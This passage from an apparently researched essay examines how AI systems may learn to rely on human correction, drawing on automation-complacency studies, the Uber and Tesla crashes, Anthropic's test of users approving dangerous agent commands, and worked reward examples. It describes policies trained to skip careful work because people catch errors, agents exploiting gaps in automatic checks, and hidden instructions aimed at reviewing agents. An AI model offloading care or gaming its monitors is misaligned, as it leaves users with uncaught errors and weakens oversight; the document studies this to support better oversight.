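When Malenfant removed this pattern, the success rate under the new instructions fell to 12.5%, and when Malenfant reversed it, the rate fell to zero. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded 89.1% of the time with the pattern removed and 100% of the time with it reversed. A different method gave credit for looking up the hazard only when doing so improved the outcome across several matched cases. The instructions it produced succeeded every time in all three versions.

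This experiment shows that selecting for good outcomes can remove a check that uses resources and currently seems unnecessary. Dependable human repairs could make a check seem unnecessary in the same way, though Malenfant didn't test that. Nobody rescued the agents, so the experiment isn't an example of learned reliance, and the method changed the models' instructions instead of the models themselves.

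### When a model isn't the last line of defence

Developers also influence how much responsibility a model takes through the documents that describe how it should behave. Srinivasan and colleagues used one such document, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, to score agents' work on consulting proposals. Such a document could tell a model that other safeguards exist and that the model isn't the last line of defence against misuse.

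Such wording is justified because a model that believes it is the only safeguard against disaster will refuse many harmless requests. Suppose an answer about chemicals has a benefit of 1 to an ordinary user, one asker in 1,000 would misuse it, and the misuse would do 5,000 units of harm. With no other safeguard, the expected harm is 5 per answer, so the model should refuse. If account checks and other barriers would stop 90% of the misuse, the expected harm is 0.5, and the model should answer.

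The calculation depends on the 90% figure being accurate. If the model and a separate filter each stop 90% of dangerous requests when working carefully, and their failures are independent, 1% get through. If each is less careful because of the other and stops only 70%, 9% get through. This ninefold increase could happen even if the designers of each safeguard made a reasonable allowance for the other.

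A model might also apply advice about other safeguards against misuse too widely. The advice doesn't cover bugs in the model's own code, but the model could learn from it that somebody else usually catches problems. A filter that blocks a dangerous request takes up none of an honest user's time, whereas a user who has to find a bug may lose an afternoon. None of the experiments here tests whether guidance about other safeguards makes a model less careful with its own work. A developer could reduce the risk by naming the safeguards it means and telling the model that they don't cover its own mistakes.

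## How dependable are people as the safety net?

The worked examples so far mostly use a fixed catch rate, often 95%. Measured rates range from above 80% in a flight simulator to below 14% among people approving a coding agent's commands, and they can fall when a machine has been working well. A policy that has learned to rely on people can therefore become more dangerous without changing.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe three increasingly demanding kinds of human oversight. A person may take over when the system reaches its limits, detect and override its bad outputs, or judge when to trust it so well that the two together do better than either alone.

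### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how companies automate an industrial process because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

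Operators lose skill as well as attention. After a long period of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may handle the plant like a beginner, and a takeover usually comes when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Operators also need time to understand what the plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to act within seconds can't do that. An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most operator training. A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that these problems remained.

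*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty participants used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected faults. Participants were supposed to notice and correct any fault the software missed.

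An early report on this research, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues' *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), gives details for 24 participants. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute period. For one group, the software caught the same number every period, either 14 or 9. For the other group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one period to the next.

Both groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes, but the group with changing reliability did better in every later period. After 40 minutes, it was catching more than 80% of the software's misses, while the group with constant reliability continued to catch few. When the researchers switched the software off completely for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still didn't catch up. In the 1993 paper, the difference disappeared when watching the gauges was the participants' only task.

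The participants who looked less often may have been using their attention sensibly. The researchers had told them to focus on steering and fuel, although they also had to supervise the software. Suppose checking a piece of work costs a user $1 and always prevents the $100 loss from an error. Checking is worthwhile if more than 1% of pieces contain an error. If a better model reduces the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, a sensible user stops checking. The user's average cost per piece falls from $1 to $0.50, but the average loss from missed errors rises from zero to $0.50.

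This doesn't fully explain the flight simulator results. Participants with constant reliability did about equally badly whether the software missed two faults every ten minutes or seven, though a sensible supervisor should watch the less reliable software more closely. Those with changing reliability faced an average of 4.5 misses and did better than either constant group. Unpredictability seems to have kept them watching, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect of the failure rate.

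In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Automation bias also affects teams, and training or instructions can't prevent it.

Monitoring can also be tiring. During a 40-minute simulated drive in a partially automated car, people got worse at detecting hazards over time. They also reported high workload and stress, so a driver who misses a hazard isn't necessarily idle.

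### The operator in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
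| 5.6 s | The car's radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The software kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 s | The software predicted a collision and suppressed braking for one second |
| About 1 s | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 s | An alarm sounded as the software began a plan to slow down gradually |
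| 0.02 s | The operator turned the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path correctly.

Uber had deliberately left emergencies like this to the operator. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they added a one-second delay in which the software could check the hazard or the operator could take control. The car gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the force of the impact.

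Uber's system also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars and brake commands could conflict. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, ran simulations that assumed the sensors worked perfectly. In these, the factory system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

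The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had been looking down towards it for an extended period as the car approached the woman. NTSB investigators found that the operator would have had a clear view of the woman for at least 5.6 seconds before the crash, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe.

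Uber's supervision of its operators was weak too. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but managers didn't check the recordings often, and usually did so after someone had reported a problem. They caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

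Sterz and colleagues propose that effective oversight requires a supervisor who can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, can control their own attention and actions, and intends to do the job. The Tempe operator had working brakes and an unobstructed view, but she wasn't paying attention, and the car didn't alert her until it was too late. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had no adequate way of preventing it.

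Engineers designed this reliance when they wrote the division of labour into the software. But the case also shows a weakness in training data from supervised driving. As long as nothing goes wrong, a trip log looks much the same whether the operator is watching the road or a television show. A company could therefore keep assuming that its operators catch most mistakes long after they have stopped paying attention.

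### Approving a coding agent's commands

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users gradually stop paying close attention to the requests.

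That figure alone doesn't show how many mistakes users miss, because most requests are probably safe. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for larger pieces of work. A plan gives them a chance to say what they want, whereas a command may be one of dozens they have to approve that day.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to measure how often people catch dangerous commands, without telling them that this was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 requests.

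Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, an automatic check that approves safe actions and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), and its success rate didn't fall in longer sessions. The testers rejected only six commands that it would have allowed. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they should have caught about 16 (13.6%). A human reviewer may therefore add less protection than their catch rate suggests, because people tend to miss the same commands the software misses.

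These results support a product that Anthropic wanted to make the default, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. People who reached 50 requests may also have been faster, less careful workers from the start, so the decline from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue. But the experiment left out sessions that skip permission requests altogether. In ordinary use, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that does this, so users have no chance to reject a dangerous command before it runs.

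Reviewing finished code takes more work than rejecting an obviously dangerous command. In the earlier experiment on misleading programs, students approved nearly half of the incorrect programs the trained model wrote. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system in a large organisation's code. A reviewer may see a short list of changes and passing tests without seeing the agent's riskiest decisions. Jarmak also warns that some reviews are only advisory, so a change can go ahead even after a reviewer has rejected it.

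### When the machine is usually right

Reviewers face a different difficulty when an AI system knows more than they do. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could improve the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. More than 420 people recruited online answered questions about factual knowledge, long texts and possible deception. The model got 68.9% of the test questions right, compared with 49.9% for the people's majority answers.

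The researchers then used each side's confidence to decide whose answer to accept. The best result was 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points that the study was too small to detect reliably. There was little to gain because people were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The model was wrong on about 31% of questions, so people's answers would have corrected fewer than three in ten of its errors even if the researchers had always known when to use them. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, so it was no use for deciding when to ask a person.

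Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions it was least confident about. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. But most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 points on questions the model got wrong, which could easily have been chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

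This part of the test had only 122 questions, so the study doesn't prove that such help is useless when a model is wrong. Experts might also do better than the general public. But the study shows why a rise in average accuracy is a poor measure of a safety net. The catch rate depends only on the cases where the model is wrong, and a person can become more accurate overall by agreeing with the model more often.

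Breaking questions into smaller parts didn't produce the same imbalance. But when a conversation might involve deception, the model created subtasks about its topic, such as gardening, and not about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. This method did not improve people's accuracy on any of the three sets of deception questions.

### How fewer errors can cause more harm

As AI systems improve, people have less reason to check their work, but a system trained while people were checking carefully may depend on those checks. In the earlier example, training favoured quick work because people caught 95% of errors. If people then checked less carefully, more of the errors from that quick work would go uncorrected.

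Suppose the company develops a better model whose error rate is 6% when it works quickly and 0.6% when it works carefully. If engineers train it on records in which people still catch 95% of errors, quick work earns 9.70 per task and careful work 7.97, so the model learns to work quickly. After release, users see fewer mistakes, so they check less and catch only 60%. As before, each missed error causes a loss of 100, and each repair causes a loss of 30 for people.

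| Per 1,000 tasks | Old model, 95% caught | New model, 95% caught | New model, 60% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Errors missed | 5 | 3 | 24 |
| Harm from missed errors | 500 | 300 | 2,400 |
| Cost of repairs | 2,850 | 1,710 | 1,080 |
| Total cost | 3,350 | 2,010 | 3,480 |

The new model makes 40% fewer errors than the old one, but nearly five times as many go unrepaired. The total cost is also slightly higher, even though people spend much less time on repairs. If the new model worked carefully, people would miss only 2.4 errors per 1,000 tasks while still catching 60%. The total cost would be 2,348, including 2,000 for the extra effort.

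More generally, if e is the error rate and q is the share of errors people catch, the rate of uncaught errors is e × (1 − q). Harm rises whenever 1 − q grows by a larger factor than e shrinks. In the example, this happens once the catch rate drops below about 92%. Small lapses matter more when the catch rate is high, because a drop from 95% to 90% doubles the number of missed errors, while a drop from 50% to 45% raises it by only a tenth.

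Subtracting a penalty for repairs from the reward would not have prevented this. When people catch 95% of errors, the new model's reward after that subtraction would be 7.99 for quick work and 7.80 for careful work. Quick work is the better choice at that catch rate and becomes a bad one only when people check less closely.

If the log records all the harm from missed errors, the next round of training could correct the problem. At a catch rate of 60%, careful work earns 7.76 and quick work earns 7.60, even without subtracting anything for repairs. The extra harm would then last only until the company retrained the model on new records.

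Retraining makes things worse if missed errors count as successes. The earlier reward subtracts 30 only for errors people catch. With that reward and the original error rates, careful work earns 7.72 and quick work earns 7.15 when people catch 95% of errors. The policy therefore works carefully, and people miss only one error in every 2,000 tasks.

Such reliable work gives people little reason to keep checking. If they then catch only 60% of errors, quick work gets a reward of 8.20 and careful work gets 7.82, so the next version learns to work quickly. It makes 100 errors per 1,000 tasks, and people miss 40 of them, which is 80 times as many as before, even though the reward is higher.

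People might notice the decline and start checking carefully again, which would push the next version back towards careful work. But their attention may recover only partly, as it did in the flight simulator when the software stopped working altogether. It may also recover late if the errors are hard to see. A security weakness, for example, can stay hidden for years.

### When the loop does not arise

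The loop depends on the catch rate falling as the system improves. An automatic check breaks the loop if its success rate stays constant, as auto mode's did over a session. However, a policy trained against such a check might still learn to exploit its gaps, as the Road Runner agent did with its automatic supervisor. A person whose only task is monitoring may also stay alert, at least in sessions as short as those in the flight simulator.

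For people's growing inattention to make the policy less careful, training must also respond to how often they catch errors. This can't happen if careful work takes no extra effort or if the company stops updating the policy. Inattention can still let more of the existing errors through, as it would with any machine.

A large enough improvement in a model's accuracy reduces harm even if people stop checking its work. In the first example, the old model made errors on 10% of tasks and people missed 5% of those errors, so 0.5% of tasks ended in harm. A new model with an error rate below 0.5% would cause less harm without any checking. The danger is greatest when a system works well enough that people stop checking it but still makes too many errors to be left alone.

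## When is it reasonable for a system to rely on human correction?

A system that never relied on people would often be slow or timid, like the overcautious car in Zhou and colleagues' simulator, or Composer when it asked questions to avoid risky edits. People also know things that a system can't find in its data, such as what a user meant by a vague request.

In the earlier example of quick and careful work, each error that people caught placed a burden of 30 on them. Suppose the burden is only 5, perhaps because the typical error is a misplaced button that a user can move in seconds. Quick work is then the better choice, with everything counted. It is worth 9.50 − 0.095 × 5 = 9.03 per task, compared with 7.95 − 0.0095 × 5 = 7.90 for careful work.

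The people doing the repairs would still be worse off by about 0.43 per task. If the recorded reward measures the company's gain, the company would be better off by 1.55. A discount or payment between those two amounts would leave both sides better off than careful work would.

### Learning when to hand over a case

Engineers can also train a system to ask for help before it makes a mistake. In learning to defer, a model either answers a case itself or passes it to a person. An older method, rejection learning, subtracts the same penalty whenever the model declines to answer, however good or bad the person's answer would be. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced this with a loss that includes the person's errors. Training minimises

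Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ) × Mᵢ + sᵢ × (Dᵢ + γ)],

where sᵢ is 1 if the model passes on case i and 0 if it answers, Mᵢ is the loss from the model's answer, Dᵢ is the loss from the person's answer, and γ is a charge for each handover. Their example is a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. It should normally pass such cases to a doctor, but not if the doctor is even worse at them.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, allow the charge to vary from case to case. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and asking about case x costs c(x), the total loss is smallest when the model defers whenever

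P(model is right | x) ≤ P(person is right | x) − c(x).

If the model has an 80% chance of being right and a doctor has a 90% chance, the model should defer only if using the doctor's time is no more than a tenth as bad as a wrong diagnosis.

Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on small photographs of animals and vehicles, using labels from crowdworkers to simulate an average person. The person alone was right 95.2% of the time and the combined system 96.3%. The model answered about half the cases and got 99.2% of those right, so the person got about 93% of the rest right. Accuracy rose only slightly, but the person had about half as much work. The loss in this test did not include a penalty for using the person's time, and a realistic penalty would have led the model to keep more cases.

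A person can be useful even if the model is more accurate overall. Madras and colleagues simulated a decision-maker who had extra information about criminal defendants but was unreliable on younger ones. The model learned to hand over more of the cases that this decision-maker handled well, and the best combinations were more accurate than either alone. The benefit depends on people being right where the model is wrong, which was rare in the test of GPT-5-mini.

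One version of Mozannar and Sontag's method resembles learned reliance. It gives less weight in training to cases that the person gets right, so that a small model can concentrate on the others. The model may do worse than an ordinary one on the cases given less weight, but it openly passes them to the person. A user who receives faulty code marked as finished, by contrast, must first discover that something is wrong.

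The method also needs an up-to-date estimate of the reviewers' accuracy. If reviewers get tired after the model is trained, it will keep sending them cases that it could now handle better itself.

In a long task, a supervisor also has to decide when to take control and when to give it back. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* that a coding agent's recent errors helped predict its later ones, although their test sessions contained only 52 errors. They then simulated a project in which each error makes further errors more likely and human checking weakens this effect. In this simulation, switching control according to recent errors worked better than leaving either the AI or the human in charge throughout.

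The best arrangement depended heavily on the cost of human time. When the simulated projects began under AI control, raising the human's fixed cost from 0.75 to 1.25 times its usual level cut the human's share of the time from 76.0% to 13.7%. A company that underestimates this cost will therefore ask for too much human help. The AI in the simulation never learned, so the results don't show how supervision would change its behaviour.

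### Who should take care?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. In the worked example, careful work by the system costs 2 per task and prevents 0.09 errors, or about 22 for each error prevented. People catch and repair 95% of the errors left to them, and each of the rest does harm worth 100. When a catch costs 30, leaving an error to people costs 33.5 on average, so the system can avoid the loss more cheaply. When a catch costs 5, that average falls to 9.75, and people become the cheaper avoiders.

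Sometimes both the system and the people checking its work should take care. Suppose checking takes people 1 unit of effort per task, whether or not they find an error, and each catch takes another 5. The table shows the total of human effort, system effort and harm from uncaught errors per task, for two levels of harm per uncaught error.

| | Harm of 100 | Harm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick work, no checking | 10.00 | 100.00 |
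| Quick work, checked | 1.98 | 6.48 |
| Careful work, no checking | 3.00 | 12.00 |
| Careful work, checked | 3.10 | 3.55 |

At the lower level of harm, it is most efficient for the system to work quickly and for people to check its work, while at the higher level it is worth having the system work carefully as well.

Holmström's problem arises when each side bears only part of the loss. When the harm is 1,000 and people check the work, careful work reduces the expected cost of errors and repairs by 4.93 per task. If the company bears a third of that cost, it gains only 1.64 from care that costs it 2, so it chooses quick work. The total expected cost per task, including care, is then 6.48 instead of 3.55. Care is worthwhile for the company only if it bears more than about 41% of the cost of errors and repairs.

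Negligence law can restore the incentive. In a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand treated an owner as negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. Applied to the precaution's effect on expected loss, this makes a company negligent if it skips care that costs 2 and saves 4.93. If the company then has to pay the whole loss, careful work becomes its cheaper choice. But a court can apply the test only if it can estimate the error rates and the cost of repairs, and companies may not have recorded the latter.

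### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people can take the blame for failures of automated systems over which they had little control. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

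The Uber operator in Tempe is a partial example. She could have prevented the crash, so some of the blame was fair, but people are bad at the kind of job she had, and Uber had hardly checked whether she was doing it.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how control affects people's sense of responsibility. The 274 participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that got into ten critical situations. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Depending on their group, they could choose from all six actions or from the four, two or one left after software greyed out unsafe ones. In the last situation, every option led to a crash.

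Participants with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The restrictions improved decisions only in the group with one option, where people had no real choice left. Participants in all groups could reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

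Participants with one option didn't hold the developer any more responsible than the other groups did. Giving overseers only one option can therefore weaken their sense of responsibility without strengthening anyone else's. The participants were volunteers in a simulation with no real consequences, and how responsible they felt doesn't determine who was responsible. Faas and colleagues also warn that designers might offer pointless choices to make overseers feel responsible.

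### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

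Companies don't have to meet these requirements yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Act's oversight rules won't directly govern two of the clearest cases in which people correct AI systems, because ordinary coding assistants aren't on the list and cars come under separate vehicle-approval law.

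In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot switched on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

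The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Business groups supporting Tesla reply in the *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that these safeguards were not standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. They say that McGee, the driver, was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause other crashes through false alarms.

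McGee could easily have avoided the crash by watching the road. But over millions of trips, some drivers will look away, and a carmaker can plan for this in a way that no single driver can. The carmaker's publicity also matters. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video in which Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Such a message undermines any warning that the driver must stay alert.

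Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If that multiple applies only to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

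The punitive award greatly changes Tesla's incentive. The jury put total compensation at about $129 million, and if Tesla paid only its third of that, others would bear most of the loss. With punitive damages, Tesla owes nearly twice the whole loss.

The case concerned Autopilot's designed reliance on drivers and the accompanying warnings, not whether training had made Autopilot drive less carefully. Florida courts can, however, find a product defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A future plaintiff might argue that training with a penalty for driver takeovers was such an alternative, but would need evidence that it would have produced a safer car.

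### Should people stop reviewing code?

If human checking is often weak, companies could stop relying on it. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that coding agents should replace people as routine code reviewers. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working time on reviews, and a change can wait more than a day for comments. Monperrus expects people to approve agent-written code without real scrutiny, because the code looks right and checking it properly takes too much effort. Separate agents would review most changes, and people would review those that are risky, architecturally new or subject to rules that require a named person to be accountable.

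Monperrus offers no new experiment, and existing results vary with the kind of check. Anthropic's automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did, but the agents in Cuadron and Gupta's study judged finished code poorly.

Monperrus suggests requiring several independent agents to agree. If three agents each accept 80% of incorrect code and their mistakes are independent, all three will still approve about 51% of it. They would approve more if they tended to miss the same faults. Monperrus acknowledges that risk, and also that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, which is a risk human reviewers don't face.

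In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view of where research should go. They argue that coding agents now fail users more by misunderstanding what they want and producing work that is hard to check than by writing code that won't run. Tests that the agent writes along with the code don't solve this, because users then have to check whether the tests match what they meant. Wang and colleagues want agents to show their work in forms that people can judge, such as visual previews, and to pause where a user might want to change direction.

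The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Monperrus still expects developers to specify what the software should do, and Wang and colleagues don't want people to read every line. They differ mainly over whether human involvement should become the exception. An agent can check code against a specification, but it can't tell from the code alone that the specification left out something the user wanted.

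Accountability is harder to delegate. Monperrus reports the objection that legal and organisational rules assume a named human decision-maker, and answers that institutions can govern agent review as they govern other automatic checks. If a company has a person sign off on changes they have no time to understand, it creates what Elish called a moral crumple zone. The company can avoid this by giving reviewers fewer changes and enough time, or by accepting responsibility for the automatic check.

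### Conditions for acceptable reliance

A system's reliance on human correction is easiest to defend when the people correcting it know about it. They need to know which errors the system leaves to them and roughly how often those errors occur. A general instruction to "review all output" doesn't include this information. The information also has to stay accurate after retraining. In the worked example, someone who agreed to supervise careful work would face ten times as many errors if a later version learned to work quickly.

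The company also has to measure the cost of human correction. The choice between quick and careful work depended on whether catching a mistake cost 5 or 30, so a company that doesn't record this cost can't know which policy is better. It should also count the time users spend checking work that turns out to be correct.

People must be able to catch and correct the system's mistakes under normal working conditions. Checking this means measuring how many errors they catch late in a shift and after months without a serious failure. They also need enough time to act, which the alarm in Tempe did not give the driver.

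Finally, the people who bear the burden should have agreed to it and had a realistic alternative. A customer who chooses a cheaper tool that needs more checking meets this condition, but an employee whose manager adds agent-written code to an already full review queue may not. As bystanders, Benavides Leon and Angulo had no say in how Tesla and its drivers divided the work of avoiding a crash. Bystanders can't agree to such an arrangement, so they have to be protected by safety rules and by requiring makers and users to pay for the harm they cause.

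## How can offloading be detected?

Suppose an old version of a coding assistant makes errors on 2% of tasks and a new version on 6%, and people fix 95% of the errors in both cases. In every 1,000 tasks, the old version makes 20 errors, of which people fix 19, and the new version makes 60, of which they fix 57. A company that tracks finished work sees its success rate fall only from 99.9% to 99.7%, even though people are fixing three times as many errors.

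Common measures leave out the errors that people intercept. *TreeIRL* (2025), which describes road tests of a self-driving system, doesn't use collisions as a measure because the safety driver would always take over first. In software, studies of code quality usually start from commits. *Between the Commits* (2026) instead examined session transcripts from a project written entirely by AI. On 15 of the 105 occasions when Claude wrote code, it introduced an error that was gone before the commit. Eight of these were in tests, four were in the program itself, and three were failures to update tests after a correct change.

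### Recording errors before anyone fixes them

The most direct measure is the intended-error rate, the share of the policy's own choices that were wrong before any correction. Engineers save each choice before a person can change it, such as a car's planned path or the code as an assistant hands it over. Graders then check a random sample without knowing which cases people corrected. If they checked only the corrected cases, they would miss every error that the supervisors missed.

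Hidden tests can grade a code snapshot, but when an operator takes over a car, there is no record of what the car would have done next. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a partial solution, in which engineers simulate the seconds after a takeover as if the operator had not intervened. The simulation starts from a real recording, which makes it more realistic than an invented scene. But it has to predict how other people would have reacted, which *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls critical to knowing whether a collision would have happened. If simulated drivers always brake in time, the method will hide errors that real drivers have to compensate for.

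Counting takeovers is easier, but the count depends on how readily the supervisor takes over. In *InterScenes* (2026), a collection of recorded driving interactions, the median time to collision fell to 0.97 seconds in takeovers and 2.99 seconds in ordinary interactions, but some safety drivers took over while the car still had plenty of room because they expected trouble. Wang and Zhou studied takeovers by ordinary drivers and found that the time to collision dropped below 2 seconds after only 142 of the 3,662 takeovers for which they could calculate it.

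### Why a correlation proves nothing

Even with good logs, finding more errors in a system's intended actions where people usually step in doesn't establish offloading, because hard cases cause both errors and corrections. Suppose a policy makes errors on 1% of easy tasks and 9% of hard ones, whether or not anyone is checking, and people mostly check the hard ones. The policy would have a higher error rate on checked tasks than on unchecked ones, even though checking doesn't affect its errors.

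| | Checked | Not checked |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 100 | 400 |
| Hard tasks | 400 | 100 |
| Errors | 37 | 13 |
| Error rate | 7.4% | 2.6% |

The policy makes errors nearly three times as often on checked tasks, although checking has no effect on it. If a coin flip decided which tasks people checked, each group would contain about 250 easy and 250 hard tasks, and both error rates would be about 5%. Random assignment also balances causes nobody thought to measure, apart from chance differences that shrink as the number of tasks grows.

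Researchers can assign checks at random during a test to see how a trained policy responds to being checked. To find out what the policy learned from corrections, they have to assign the corrections at random during training.

### Taking the corrections away

In a removal test, researchers run the policy with nobody correcting it and count its errors. If those errors could hurt someone, they use a simulator or an isolated copy of the software project. The test measures how much the system currently depends on people, but it doesn't show that the system learned to rely on them, because a policy that can't do the task also fails. For evidence of learned reliance, researchers compare policies that were trained differently. Könighofer and colleagues, for example, trained snake agents with and without the filter, then tested both groups with it switched off.

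Removing human correction can also make a policy look more careless than it is. After an uncorrected error, the policy may reach situations it never encountered in training, where a human always stepped in first. Suppose two policies each make a first error in 5 of 100 runs. One recovers every time, while the other makes four more errors in each of those runs. The first makes 5 errors in total and the second makes 25, although they were equally careful before the first error. Researchers should therefore report first errors separately, though later errors still matter for safety.

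### Training copies with different amounts of help

A dose-response test checks whether an effect changes with the amount of its supposed cause. Researchers train copies of one model on the same tasks, but people or software correct a different share of each copy's errors (0%, 50%, 80% or 95%). All the copies then work without help. If corrections cause reliance, the intended-error rate should differ between the copies.

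The expected pattern depends on the reward. In the worked example, which penalised missed errors, quick work earned more reward than careful work only when the catch rate was above about 78%. The copies trained at catch rates of 0% and 50% should therefore be careful and those at 80% and 95% careless, with carelessness jumping between 50% and 80% instead of rising steadily. When missed errors counted as successes instead, quick work earned more only below about 74%, so the copies at 0% and 50% should be careless and the others careful. Researchers need to write down which pattern they expect before training, or they could interpret almost any result as evidence of offloading.

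Models also learn from corrections, so researchers should compare some copies whose mistakes are caught at the same rate and that differ only in the penalty for needing a correction. They also need several training runs at each setting, because two copies trained the same way can differ by chance.

### Giving notice of review

Researchers can also give a finished model the same tasks with different notices, assigned at random. One notice could say that a person will fix any mistakes, another that a person will reject work with mistakes, and a third that nobody will look at the work. A fourth could be an irrelevant sentence of similar length, to test whether added text alone changes the results. If the model makes more errors only with the first notice, it is responding to the prospect of repair.

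The vaguer notices in earlier experiments had no consistent effect. Even if better-worded notices made no difference, the model could still have a careless habit that applies to every task. A notice can also make a task look like a test.

### Models that recognise tests

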